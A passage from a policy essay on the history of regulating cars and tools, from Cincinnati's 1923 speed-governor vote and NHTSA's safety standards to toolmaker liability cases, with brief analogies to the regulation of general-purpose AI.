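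In 1917 Cincinnati limited cars to eight miles an hour in the business district and fifteen in residential areas, and in return confined pedestrians to pavements and crosswalks. Motorists generally ignored the limits. In June 1922 a committee led by a lawyer, Eli Frankenstein, announced a petition for an ordinance requiring every car in the city to have a governor set at 25 miles an hour. About 42,000 people signed it, more than a tenth of the population.

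Cincinnati Magazine reports that the supporters had $1,392.66 and the opponents raised $7,365.50. All of the supporters' money came from Walter Pentlarge, a manufacturer who had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915. The opponents had 2,200 donors, some of them large corporations. The supporters bought quarter-page advertisements telling voters that their children's lives were at stake, while the opponents bought full pages and predicted economic ruin. Estate agents said property values would plummet, and insurers said their rates would soar. Because the ordinance would have kept out any car without a governor, the opponents argued that it "builds a wall around the city". A congressman expected the courts to strike the ordinance down. The opponents' most important argument was that a governor acts on the engine, so a driver could shift into neutral at the top of a hill and coast down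 without the governor limiting the car's speed.

In November 1923 the ordinance lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012. Three times as many people had signed the petition as voted for the measure. Signing took little effort and the advertising came afterwards, so we can't tell from these figures how many people changed their minds. Money probably mattered, as the opponents outspent the supporters by five to one. But the opponents included the Central Labor Council and the Academy of Medicine as well as car dealers.

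Two of the objections were sound. A single city could not easily regulate cars from elsewhere, although a state or national law would have solved this. The problem with hills was also real. The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on the Motor Vehicle* (1924) explains that many commercial fleets already used engine governors, mainly to save on repairs. Some of their drivers disengaged the clutch on downhill stretches to keep up a high average speed, which made accidents more likely. Yet the committee, whose chairman was president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, concluded that a practical governor acting on the speed of the vehicle itself "would be desirable". In a survey of police chiefs published in 1926, 318 favoured compulsory governors and 161 opposed them. The suggested maximum speeds averaged about 35 miles an hour.

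Cincinnati had 103 traffic deaths in the year of the vote, 157 in 1929 and 201 in 1934. Traffic was also growing, so we can't estimate from these numbers how many lives the ordinance would have saved.

### From the car to the jaywalker

Norton argues that the Cincinnati ballot, more than any other event, persuaded car makers, dealers and motoring clubs that they had to change what people thought streets were for. They already had a useful word in "jaywalker", which meant someone who did not know how to walk in a city. A "jay" was a country bumpkin. Norton searched five large newspapers and found 119 articles that used "jaywalker" up to 1922, and 124 in 1924 alone.

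Part of the increase may have come from a news service that the manufacturers' trade association set up. Reporters filled in a form about each accident, and the association decided who was to blame and sent the resulting statistics back to the papers. George Graham, who ran the project, had announced before the first forms arrived that most accidents were the pedestrian's fault. By November 1924 a New York traffic magistrate, Bruce Cobb, was complaining that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 percent of accidents.

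Los Angeles then put the new view into law. A coalition of business groups, whose president was a regional salesman for the car maker Studebaker, hired a doctoral student, Miller McClintock, to draft a traffic code. From January 1925, the code required downtown pedestrians to keep to crosswalks and obey signals, and fined those who did not. Earlier rules of this kind had failed because people ignored them. In Kansas City, women had hit policemen with their parasols. Los Angeles's automobile club therefore persuaded the city to delay enforcement until the club had run a publicity campaign. At first the police mostly blew whistles at offenders and let the crowd laugh at them. They began making arrests later. The code became a model for cities across the country.

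By 1930, according to Norton's *What Are Streets For?* (2008), the accepted remedies for road deaths were controlling pedestrians, teaching safety in schools, penalizing reckless drivers and building better highways. Limiting the car itself was no longer part of the discussion.

Norton documents the industry's aims well, but the industry's effect on public opinion is harder to establish. He concedes that he cannot prove car advertising determined what newspapers wrote, and that the coverage in Los Angeles may have matched what readers already thought. Scott Bottles, another historian, holds that the public there simply chose the car. The Cincinnati result gives that view some support, since 87 percent of voters rejected governors even though most city families in the 1920s did not own a car.

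On either account, this history is weak evidence that punishing drivers works better than limiting cars. Ministers and voters rejected compulsory governors because of predictions, some of them good, and no city tried requiring them.

### The return of the governor

The modern version, intelligent speed assistance, works out the local speed limit from satellite positioning and a digital map, from a camera that reads road signs, or from both. A passive system only warns the driver, while an active one cuts the power so the car stops accelerating. Both kinds avoid a basic fault of the Cincinnati governor, which would have held a car to 25 miles an hour on every road in the city.

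| Place | Who must have the device | What it does | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Makers must fit it to every new car | Warns the driver | In force since July 2024 |
| Virginia | Reckless drivers, if a judge orders it | Stops acceleration past the limit | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| Washington State | Drivers convicted of certain serious speeding offences | Stops acceleration past the limit | Starts in 2029 |
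| New York City | Owners of vehicles with 16 school-zone camera tickets in 12 months | Stops acceleration past the limit | State law passed; city bill pending |

The European rule is a product standard that does not cap speed. Governing's *Vehicle Speed-Limiting Technology Gets a Foothold in State Law* describes the required systems as sending a warning that a driver can ignore. American campaigners sometimes blur the distinction between warning drivers and limiting their speed. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Stop Super Speeders Act Included in State Budget* (2026), a press release from the law's sponsor, describes devices that prevent speeding and adds that the technology is already standard in new European cars.

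In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring a speed-warning system in new cars, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He argued that vehicle standards were a federal matter and that a separate Californian rule would create a patchwork of regulations. His objection resembled the earlier complaint about a wall around Cincinnati, but on a larger scale. The American laws that have passed avoid this objection by regulating convicted or repeatedly ticketed drivers instead of manufacturers.

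Virginia's law lets judges order the device for two to six months. WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* describes a demonstration in which the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor, an alarm sounded, and the car stayed at 25 miles an hour on one street and 45 on another. *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026) reports that about 100 drivers had one by November. They can override it twice per journey, for thirty seconds each time and by no more than five miles an hour. Some have found that it mistakes a motorway for a slower road alongside. It also cannot apply the brakes, so the objection about hills that opponents raised in 1923 still has some force.

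The original bill for New York's law would have covered drivers with six speed or red-light camera tickets in a year, about 150,000 people. Legislators cut that to fewer than 18,000 by counting only speeding tickets and raising the threshold to 16, according to Streetsblog NYC's *State Lawmakers Pass Gov. Hochul's 'Stop Super Speeders' Proposal* (2026). A first order lasts 12 months, a second 24 and a third 36, and a fourth has no end date. Owners pay, though the city will cover the cost for people on low incomes. Taxis, government vehicles and commercial vehicles with several regular drivers are exempt.

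The state only authorised the city to set up this programme. *Super-Speeder Law Takes One Big Leap Forward* (Sussman, 2026) reports that a City Council bill would start it on 26 May 2027. *Cycle of Rage* (Kuntzman, 2026), a column that urges Council members to sponsor the bill, reports that 26 of them had still not done so in late November.

### What the evidence supports

The first argument for these laws is that penalties fail. *Governing* cites research suggesting that 75 percent of people with suspended licences continue to drive, but does not name the study. The figure doesn't measure how much they drive, so it would include someone who cut back to essential trips, even though the suspension had reduced the danger. It does show that a rule about who may drive depends on someone checking licences. In 2025 a driver in Brooklyn with a suspended licence and nearly 100 traffic violations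 in two years killed a mother and two of her children.

The second piece of evidence is the crash rate among frequent speeders. Kuntzman reports city figures in which drivers with 20 camera tickets are four times as likely to crash as others, and those with 25 are fifteen times as likely. These drivers may also cover more miles or take other risks, which a limiter would not change. According to the sponsor's press release, excessive speed plays a role in about a third of American road deaths, so even a perfect limiter in every car would not prevent most of them.

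The best trial result comes from New York City's own vehicles. Speeding incidents fell by 64 percent in 500 vehicles with active devices, compared with control groups, according to *New York mandates ISA for "super-speeders"* by Global NCAP, which campaigns for the technology. The city has since decided to fit the device across a non-emergency fleet of more than 7,000 vehicles. The trial is good evidence that the device reduces speeding when drivers have little reason to resist it. City employees do not own their vehicles and could face discipline for tampering, so a private owner with sixteen tickets may behave differently. The result measures speeding, not injuries. Virginia's programme could eventually provide evidence on injuries, but 100 drivers over four months are too few to reveal a change in crashes.

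Supporters also point to alcohol interlocks, which test a driver's breath before the engine will start. American courts widely impose them on repeat drunk drivers. Patrick Kepp, a Maryland police lieutenant, said at the Virginia event that reoffending was significantly lower with interlocks. Kepp lost his legs after a driver going 162 miles an hour hit him. The comparison is close because both devices let a known offender keep driving while blocking one dangerous act.

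### When a limit works better than a penalty

Penalties for speeding depend on detecting it. In 1908 the police had few reliable ways to measure speed, which gave Cox's proposal much of its appeal. New York's cameras now record speeding around schools in great detail, but a ticket costs only $50. A police officer on Staten Island collected 547 speed and red-light violations in about four years and kept driving.

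His record shows that a small fine does not deter everyone, but a heavier penalty might have worked on him. IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance in Washington* (2026), a case study from an American road safety institute, says that wealthier drivers can absorb fines, while poorer drivers fall into debt and lose their licences without driving more safely, so raising fines may not be enough. Suspending licences is the next step up, but some drivers ignore the suspension, and for those who obey, the effect ends when the suspension does. Michael Cassidy, a retired Virginia judge, asked what happens on the day the suspension ends or the driver pays off the fine. The same question applies to a limiter that is removed after six months.

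The burden on lawful drivers has changed most since 1923. Cincinnati's speed governors would have slowed every driver in the city to stop the reckless ones. New York would choose which cars to limit from its record of offences, so careful drivers would lose nothing. A limiter can also be milder for offenders than the alternative. Hurd reports that Virginians who can choose between the device and a licence that only lets them commute tend to choose the device.

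The same test is useful for general-purpose AI. If a developer removes an ability from a model to stop a few people from misusing it, every other user loses that ability too, as in Cincinnati. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can instead restrict only the accounts with a record of misuse, which is closer to what New York plans. It cannot do that with an open-weight model, because users run their own copies.

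Burns's objection about tampering still applies, and modern laws address it mainly by adding more conduct rules. Virginia can jail a driver who removes or alters the device, and one driver there has already got into trouble for trying. New York's law covers every vehicle registered in the offender's name, and the state can refuse to transfer a registration if it suspects evasion. Under the Council bill, an owner who fails to install the device and then gets another camera ticket would owe between $1,500 and $2,500. A capability limit on a machine that the owner keeps therefore still needs police and courts to enforce it. In New York, 32 percent of the drivers over the threshold have plates from other states, and New York cannot revoke those registrations. It is also still unclear how an officer who stops a car would know that it should have a limiter.

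## Vehicle safety standards: what changed in 1966 and what it achieved

The US federal government left car design to manufacturers for four decades after Los Angeles began fining jaywalkers. The Society of Automotive Engineers wrote most of the safety rules, and states often copied its recommendations on brakes, headlamps and windscreen wipers. In 1966 Congress gave a federal agency the power to set product standards for every new car. People who say that regulation made driving safe usually mean this law.

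### From the driver to the vehicle

Courts made car manufacturers liable for careless manufacturing before Congress set safety standards. Donald MacPherson was driving his Buick when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled and he was thrown out. He had bought the car from a dealer, and under the usual rule a maker owed a duty of care only to its direct customers. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court held that a maker owes that duty to anyone likely to use a product that is dangerous when carelessly made. A supplier had made the wheel, but Buick could have found the weakness by inspecting it, so Buick had to pay. Baroness Kennedy relied on the same principle in 2025 when she compared AI companies with Ford.

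The ruling helped people whose cars broke, but it did little for drivers killed by cars that worked as designed, for example when a rigid steering column was pushed into a driver's chest. In 1966 a federal appeals court held in *Evans v. General Motors* that makers had no duty to build cars that were safe in a collision, because collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose. Liability law therefore barely covered dangerous design when Congress took up the subject. Another appeals court disagreed with *Evans* in 1968, holding in *Larsen v. General Motors* that makers did have such a duty because they can foresee collisions.

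William Haddon, a physician and epidemiologist, supplied the reasoning for going further. He separated the causes of a crash from the causes of the injuries. An injury occurs when the body absorbs more energy than its tissues can bear. In a crash, this usually happens a moment after the car hits something, when the people inside hit the steering column, the windscreen or the road. Haddon listed what the person, the vehicle and the surroundings contribute before, during and after a crash. For example, drunkenness matters before the crash, a rigid steering column during it and a slow ambulance afterwards. On this analysis, engineers can prevent deaths without knowing who was at fault or changing how people drive.

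The lawyer Ralph Nader argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) that cars were needlessly dangerous and that a federal agency should regulate them. *Cars and Carnage*, a review essay (Tedlow and Hundt, 1992), praises Nader's title for attacking the industry's position that drivers, not cars, kill people. General Motors hired detectives to look into Nader's private life, and its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. Traffic deaths had also risen, from 5.2 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1961 to 5.5 in 1965. Some observers think this rise, together with new state rules and federal purchasing requirements, started modern safety regulation.

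Both houses passed the legislation unanimously. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2017), it had two parts. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act required the government to set standards for new vehicles from January 1967. The Highway Safety Act required every state to run a programme covering driver performance, accident records and traffic control. Congress therefore added rules for cars while keeping the rules for drivers. Haddon became the first head of the new agency, which has been called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) since 1970.

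### How an American standard works

A typical standard describes a test and the result that a vehicle must achieve, and leaves the engineering to the maker. In the 1970s, for instance, one of them limited how much fuel could leak after something hit the car from behind at 30 miles an hour. The Congressional Research Service describes a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

1. NHTSA publishes a proposed standard, takes comments and explains its final decision, which companies can challenge in court.
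2. The maker tests its own vehicles and fixes a permanent label to each one, certifying that it complies. NHTSA does not check this in advance.
3. Once a model is on sale, NHTSA buys some from dealers and tests them.
4. NHTSA also investigates defects, which can turn up in a car that meets every standard. It uses owners' complaints and, under a law of 2000, reports of deaths, injuries and defects that makers must file.
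5. If a car has a safety defect or breaks a standard, the maker must tell the owners and repair it free of charge. NHTSA can order a recall if the maker refuses.

Manufacturers start most recalls themselves. Of the 1,039 recalls in 2016, NHTSA's findings influenced only 92. A recall fixes only the cars that owners bring in. Between 2013 and 2015, about 67 percent of vehicles were repaired in recalls of fewer than 10,000, but only 49 percent in recalls of more than a million. In recalls that large, owners are harder to trace and spare parts run out.

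Recalls also have a legal limit. In 1988 a federal appeals court rejected NHTSA's attempt to make General Motors recall cars whose rear wheels locked under braking, because the agency had no engineering evidence of a failure and the drivers might have been at fault. Tedlow and Hundt conclude that NHTSA cannot recall even the riskiest model as long as its parts do not break. That leaves standards as the only way to deal with a car whose design is dangerous.

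A minimum standard can also weaken the pressure that liability puts on manufacturers to exceed it. Under the 1966 Act, a manufacturer that complies can still be sued, but compliance helps in court. A woman in Florida burned to death when another vehicle hit her 1977 Plymouth Volare from behind and the fuel tank exploded. A jury awarded $3 million in punitive damages against Chrysler, but a court overturned the award in 1986 because the company had met the federal test at 30 miles an hour. The crash had involved a speed of 55, and safer tank designs existed.

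In the European Union, a maker needs official approval before it can sell a new type of car. A designated laboratory tests sample vehicles, a national authority approves the type, and the other member states must accept that approval. The maker then certifies that each car it builds matches the approved type, and officials check its production. The American system lets makers sell a new model sooner, but the first government test may come after thousands of people have bought it.

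Even when regulators must approve a car before sale, they still have to trust its maker. Volkswagen obtained official approval for its diesel cars in both Europe and the United States, where emissions rules, unlike safety rules, require a certificate before sale. The cars' software detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Investigators exposed this in 2015, after researchers measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

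### Counting the lives saved

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the agency's standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. The study behind this announcement, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), estimates that safety technologies prevented that many deaths, but attributes only 552,174 of them, or 64 percent, to the federal standards. It attributes the rest to manufacturers adopting the technologies voluntarily.

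The researchers separate voluntary installation from the effect of each standard by using the share of new cars that had the device just before NHTSA proposed the rule. If 30 percent already had it, they count that 30 percent as voluntary in every later year. Once all new cars have the device, they credit the other 70 percent to the standard.

This assumes that voluntary adoption would have stopped at 30 percent, which seems unlikely for a device that was spreading quickly. The method can also understate the standards' effect, because some early devices may not have met the eventual standard, and a maker that expected a rule may have acted before the agency proposed one. For technologies that were already popular, though, it probably overstates their effect.

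The money works out as follows, in 2019 dollars:

| | All safety technologies | Share credited to the standards |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including extra fuel | $1.05 trillion | $0.59 trillion |
| Benefits, including quality of life | $17.3 trillion | $10.9 trillion |
| Economic benefits alone | $3.7 trillion | $2.3 trillion |

Most of the $17.3 trillion is the value that people place on staying alive and healthy. Simons and colleagues put the cost of a death in 2019 at $11.3 million, of which $9.7 million is for lost quality of life and the rest for lost work, medical care and similar costs. Even if lost quality of life is excluded, the standards return almost four dollars for each dollar spent. By 2019 the average new car carried about $2,400 of safety equipment beyond what every car had in 1965, which added 239 pounds to its weight.

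*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) estimates that these technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Kahane started with NHTSA's evaluations of individual technologies rather than inferring the total from the falling death rate. These evaluations typically compared deaths in cars built just before and just after a model received the device.

If 1,000 drivers would die in frontal crashes in cars built to the safety level of 1960, energy-absorbing steering columns would cut those deaths by 12.1 percent, to 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts would cut the remaining deaths by 42 percent, to 510, and air bags would cut those by 25.3 percent, to 381. Together, the three devices would save 619 drivers. Kahane ran this calculation in reverse, starting with the actual deaths in the federal database of fatal crashes and calculating how many more people would have died as he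 removed one device at a time from the cars, newest first.

Nobody can identify the people saved in this way, and Kahane calls the assumption that they exist a "leap of faith". He also assumes that Americans would have driven just as much, and in the same way, without the equipment. If twice as many people had been dying, the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing. The figure is best read as the effect of the equipment with everything else held fixed, which is not quite the same as the effect of the law.

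### A belt and a law to wear it

Seat belts account for 329,715 of the 613,501 lives Kahane estimates were saved, more than all the other devices combined. Federal standards required belts in new cars from 1968, but most Americans did not wear them.

NHTSA first tried to solve this problem by changing the car. *Testimony of Cary Coglianese* (2013) describes a standard adopted in 1972 that provided for continuous buzzers or interlocks, which stopped the engine from starting until people had fastened their belts. The interlock was a capability limit, like the speed governor that Cincinnati rejected, and motorists hated it. In October 1974, Congress took away NHTSA's power to require it.

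Ten years later the states began to regulate people's conduct in cars. New York passed the first law requiring adults to wear seat belts in 1984, and every state except New Hampshire eventually followed. The Congressional Research Service, drawing on Kahane's study, reports that belts saved about 800 lives a year before police could ticket people for not wearing them and about 6,000 a year afterwards. Kahane found that all safety technologies together saved about 4,800 lives in 1984 and about 11,300 in 1988. This was the only abrupt improvement in half a century, and it came mostly from equipment that cars had already had for years.

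A federal product standard helped bring about these conduct rules. In 1984 the Department of Transportation ordered car makers to install air bags or belts that fastened automatically, but offered to drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate laws requiring seat belt use. Car makers then paid for campaigns for such laws. Too few states met the federal conditions, so the country ended up with both the laws and the air bags.

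It makes little sense to divide the 329,715 lives saved between seat belts and the fines for not wearing them, because the belts achieved little until the fines were introduced, and the fines would have achieved nothing in cars without belts. Simons and colleagues count the lives that belt laws and publicity helped to save but leave out what most of those campaigns cost, so their ratio of benefits to costs makes the equipment look somewhat more cost-effective than it was.

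### Riskier driving, older trends and people on foot

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the standards had not reduced deaths. He reasoned that drivers in safer cars have less to fear from a crash and so take more risks. Deaths from the extra crashes would offset the lives saved inside cars, and more of the people killed would be pedestrians.

Kahane's estimates assume that people drive the same way with or without the equipment, so they cannot show whether Peltzman's theory is right. That requires data on overall deaths. Tedlow and Hundt report that the economist Robert Crandall and colleagues rejected the theory in 1986 and estimated that highway deaths would have been about 40 percent higher without the safety features adopted since the agency began.

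The trend in pedestrian deaths is also evidence against Peltzman's argument. According to WBUR (2024), a Boston radio station, deaths in 2022 were at a 40-year high and 83 percent above a low reached in 2009. They must therefore have fallen between the early 1980s and 2009, while Americans started wearing seat belts and carmakers added air bags. People may have walked less in those years, and some drivers surely do take more risks in a safer car, but it is hard to believe that the added risk-taking cancelled out most of the benefit.

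The death rate was already falling before 1966, which makes the effect of federal standards harder to judge. It fell from 8.8 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1947 to 5.2 in 1961, or nearly 4 percent a year, with no federal standards. It then fell from 5.5 in 1966 to 1.08 in 2014, or a little over 3 percent a year. These figures alone give no sign that Congress's action in 1966 made a difference.

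Kahane accepts much of this. He estimates that the death rate for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 percent between 1960 and 2012. Vehicle technology alone would have cut it by 56 percent, and all other factors alone by 57 percent. Those other factors include motorways, better emergency medicine, campaigns against drunk driving and a population with fewer young drivers.

Most of the gain from causes other than vehicle technology, however, came between 1965 and 1975, when the baby boomers grew out of their most dangerous years and the government completed many of the interstate highways. From 1983 to 2012, those causes reduced risk by only about 16 percent, while vehicle technology, including the wider use of belts, halved it. The old trend had therefore largely ended by the 1980s, and safer cars and belt laws kept the death rate falling.

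The standards did very little for people outside the car. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists accounted for only 2,936 of the 613,501 lives saved in Kahane's total, less than half of one percent. GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted about 4,400 pedestrian deaths in 2008 and 6,300 in 2018, and found that NHTSA still had not decided whether to include pedestrian tests in its safety ratings. NHTSA first proposed a standard to protect people outside the vehicle in September 2024.

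According to the legal scholar Gregory Shill, whose explanation is summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Solving the Pedestrian Safety Crisis*, the safety movement of the 1960s cared about drivers, and NHTSA has treated the car buyer as the person to protect ever since. *Regulating the Pedestrian Safety Crisis* compares the danger of large vehicles to pollution, because buyers enjoy the comfort while someone else bears the added risk. Lewis, in *Pedestrian Safety and Vehicle Regulatory Capture* (2026), blames the industry's influence over its regulator.

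Shill's explanation seems sufficient for the early decades, since asking what happens to people inside a crashing car, as Haddon did, leads naturally to belts and padding. It doesn't explain why NHTSA waited so long after pedestrian deaths began to rise. The European Union adopted new requirements for manufacturers in 2009, and its pedestrian deaths fell by 19 percent between 2010 and 2018. So product standards can protect bystanders, but a regulator has to set out to protect them because buyers will not demand it.

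### Did the courts stop the rules?

Congress expected NHTSA to work mainly by writing standards that forced carmakers to improve their cars. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), argue that American courts and politicians defeated this plan. Their account, which dates back to a 1987 article, is probably the most influential history of the agency.

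Mashaw and Harfst treat *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972) as the turning point. NHTSA had written a standard for devices that protect people automatically in a crash. The court accepted most of it but sent the rule back because the agency had not described the test dummies precisely enough. NHTSA lost two other cases that year. Judges were much more lenient about recalls, and according to Mashaw and Harfst, the agency turned to recalls and stopped writing ambitious rules. By the late 1970s, manufacturers were recalling more cars in some years than they sold.

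Mashaw and Harfst regard this as a poor exchange, since they find no demonstrable effect of recalls on overall safety. NHTSA returned to writing rules around 2000, but mostly required equipment that carmakers were already installing. One of their examples is electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. It was standard on one make in 1998, and the government required it in all new cars from the 2012 model year. They argue that deferring to the industry's timetable may have led to deaths, especially during the long fight over air bags.

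Coglianese doubts that the court defeats of 1972 paralysed NHTSA. The agency issued an average of 56 final rules a year from 1973 to 1976, slightly more than in the four years before the defeats. New proposals fell sharply only after Congress revoked the interlock in 1974. NHTSA also fixed the dummy rule in about nine months. Over four decades, courts ruled on only about 2 percent of its safety rules, and the agency won outright in 61 percent of those cases.

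He offers three other explanations for the slowdown. A new agency writes many rules at first because none exist yet, and some of the early ones copied the engineers' recommendations. Public support faded after the interlock. The agency's budget for operations and research also shrank. He adds that the recall totals are misleading because they include the many recalls that carmakers started voluntarily.

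Coglianese is more convincing about timing, because a theory that blames one court case doesn't easily explain a four-year delay. But some of his other evidence is beside the point. He notes that NHTSA's safety rules grew from 218 pages in 1976 to 572 in 2002, but page counts don't show whether a rule made anyone do something new.

The cost estimates from Simons and colleagues are a better test because they isolate what the standards added to each car. The standards added $327 in 1976 and $315 in 1986, so the standstill was real. The added cost then tripled to $961 by 1996, apparently mostly because of air bags, before falling to $871 in 2003. This fits neither a permanent retreat nor steady activity. The agency's most expensive requirement of the 1990s grew out of the same effort that the court had interrupted in 1972, which suggests that the defeats and the politics around them delayed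 strong rules more than they prevented them.

### What a vehicle standard takes for granted

In October 2026 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the BBC that washing machines face more safety rules than AI (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*). He said the same of milk. He wants global regulation with an emergency brake for developers and compulsory incident reports (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*). "We know how to do this for other products," he said of the reports (The Jerusalem Post, *AI is less regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns*).

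Regulators knew how to write safety standards for cars partly because everyone knew what a car was for. It carries people along roads, and it can hit something with its front, side or rear, or roll over. NHTSA could therefore go through the vehicle part by part, and by 1976 it had about 50 standards covering almost everything from windscreen wipers to fuel tanks. A general-purpose AI model has uses that its developer never planned, so nobody can draw up the same kind of list of standards for it.

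The agency also needed tests that gave the same result every time, which was the underlying issue with the dummies in the Chrysler case. A maker can't certify its own cars if two laboratories using slightly different dummies might get opposite results. The tests must also resemble real crashes. The Volare's fuel tank passed its test at one speed, but the car crashed at another. It is still unclear whether anyone can write such tests for general-purpose AI.

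Finally, regulators had a great many accidents to learn from. The federal database has recorded every fatal crash on American roads since 1975, and in 2012 alone 21,696 people died in cars and light trucks. Even with this much data, some safety features took years to evaluate. Makers phased in tyre-pressure monitors between 2006 and 2008, but Kahane's 2015 study left them out because NHTSA had not yet measured their effect on crashes.

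Smith's two proposals depend on these conditions to different degrees. An emergency brake for AI would be a product standard, so somebody would have to specify a test to show that it works. Incident reports need no such test, and they would begin to supply the missing data. Police recorded fatal car crashes anyway, because a crash leaves a wreck and a body in a public place. Many AI failures would leave nothing an outsider could see, so a regulator would depend much more on what the developer chose to disclose.

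The car industry's record is a reason to back disclosure rules with real penalties. In 2000, after a scandal over Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers, Congress required carmakers to send NHTSA early warnings of defects. General Motors nevertheless withheld critical information about an ignition switch that could slip out of position and disable the air bags. The company acknowledged 15 deaths. According to the Congressional Research Service, NHTSA imposed the maximum civil penalty of $35 million, and the Department of Justice later collected another $900 million. NHTSA also admitted that it had failed to follow up on trends in data it already had.

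## How the law separates a tool from its harmful use

A carmaker has to pay when a wheel it should have inspected crumbles, but not when bank robbers escape in one of its cars. The robbers chose to misuse a car that worked properly, so the law punishes them alone. Courts and legislatures generally follow this rule but make exceptions for particular tools.

A person has to do more than own something to break a conduct rule, but can break a ban or a product standard by making, selling or keeping a thing without ever using it. In the United States, for example, keeping an unregistered machine gun is a crime even if nobody has ever fired it.

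Most tools are subject to several kinds of rules at once. Coglianese and Crum (2025) give the example of the knife in *Regulating Multifunctionality*. Many governments restrict switchblades and long knives in public, and airports keep almost all knives out of aircraft cabins. Surgeons need a licence, hospitals count their instruments so that none is left inside a patient, and criminal law punishes stabbings. The practical problem is deciding when rules about conduct need support from rules about the tool.

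### Makers whose products have lawful uses

Universal and Disney sued Sony because people were using its Betamax video recorder to copy films and programmes from television. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. Copyright law had no rule about companies that sell copying equipment, so the Court borrowed one from patent law. Patent law holds a company liable for knowingly selling a part made especially for infringing a patent, but not for selling a "staple article", an ordinary product with other substantial uses. Sony could therefore sell its recorder as long as the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

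The Court reasoned that a ruling against Sony would have given two studios control over a machine that people also used for other things. The studios owned well under 10 percent of television programming, and many other producers did not mind if viewers recorded a programme to watch later. The Court also held that recording a programme at home for later viewing was lawful even without permission. It did not specify how much of a machine's use had to be lawful.

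That omission mattered in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people copy files directly from each other's computers. An expert for the film and music companies classed 75 percent of the available files as infringing and another 15 percent as probably infringing. Three justices thought the evidence of lawful use was too thin to protect the software. Three others thought the remaining tenth was enough, because only about 9 percent of the recordings in the Sony case had clear authorisation and because lawful file-sharing was likely to grow. Justice Breyer, writing for the second group, added that a descrambler would get no protection even if someone could think of a lawful use for it.

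The Court left that disagreement unresolved and decided the case on inducement. A company that distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for its users' infringements, even if the device also has lawful uses. Both companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that copyright owners had sued. Neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both earned more from advertising as copying increased. StreamCast's chief technology officer had written that the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued".

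Inducement is a narrow test because it depends on what the company said and did. According to a footnote in the opinion, a missing filter would not have been enough without other evidence of intent, so a company that gave away identical software without leaving such evidence could have won.

In March 2026 the Court narrowed liability further in *Cox v. Sony Music*. A jury had awarded record companies and other copyright owners $1 billion against Cox, an internet provider whose customers shared pirated music. All nine justices agreed Cox was not liable. The majority held that a provider is liable only if it induces infringement or offers a service tailored to it. This seemingly ends an older rule that made a company liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it (Ochoa 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). Justice Sotomayor agreed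 with the result but worried that copyright owners would have little recourse against large-scale infringement, according to Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, think the majority misread earlier cases but consider the decision good on balance, partly because its standard is relatively workable.

These three cases are the strongest precedents for shielding toolmakers from liability, but all of them concern copyright. They are weaker precedents for tools that can kill people, because if a court is too generous to a maker of video recorders, studios only lose some income.

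### Owners who intend a crime

Crowbars and screwdrivers are common household tools that burglars also use. In England, the Theft Act 1968 deals with this by making it an offence to carry any article outside the home for use in a burglary or theft. Prosecutors must prove that purpose, but they can use the fact that someone made or adapted the article for burglary as evidence. In the leading case, *R v Ellames* (1974), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man who had equipment from a past robbery, because the Act covers only future use.

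In *R v Doukas* (1978), a hotel waiter had brought his own bottles of wine to work, planning to sell them to guests as the hotel's and keep the money. The possession offence then covered cheating as well as theft, and the court upheld his conviction. The case shows that almost any object can count as a criminal's tool. An offence of this kind places little burden on honest owners, but it is useful only if the police find the offender before the crime and can prove what he planned.

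Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, in force since 2008, takes a similar approach to hacking tools. It punishes anyone who makes or supplies a program intending it to be used in a computer crime, obtains one for that purpose, or supplies one "believing that it is likely to be used" in such a crime. The maximum sentence is two years.

Adam Mudd, the best-known offender, was an easy case. As a teenager he wrote Titanium Stresser, a program that knocked websites offline by flooding them with traffic, and rented it out. Customers used it to launch about 1.7 million attacks, and Mudd carried out some himself. He pleaded guilty, and in 2017 the Court of Appeal reduced his sentence to 21 months.

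The section is much harder to apply to a program that scans a network for weak points. Security staff need it to find flaws before intruders do, but whoever publishes it knows that some intruders will download it. Under official guidance, prosecutors should consider whether the program has a wide lawful market and many legitimate users. This is close to the test in *Sony*, but a supplier can now go to prison because of what they believed, even though knowledge was not enough for damages in *Cox*.

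### Chemicals that are weapons unless the purpose is lawful

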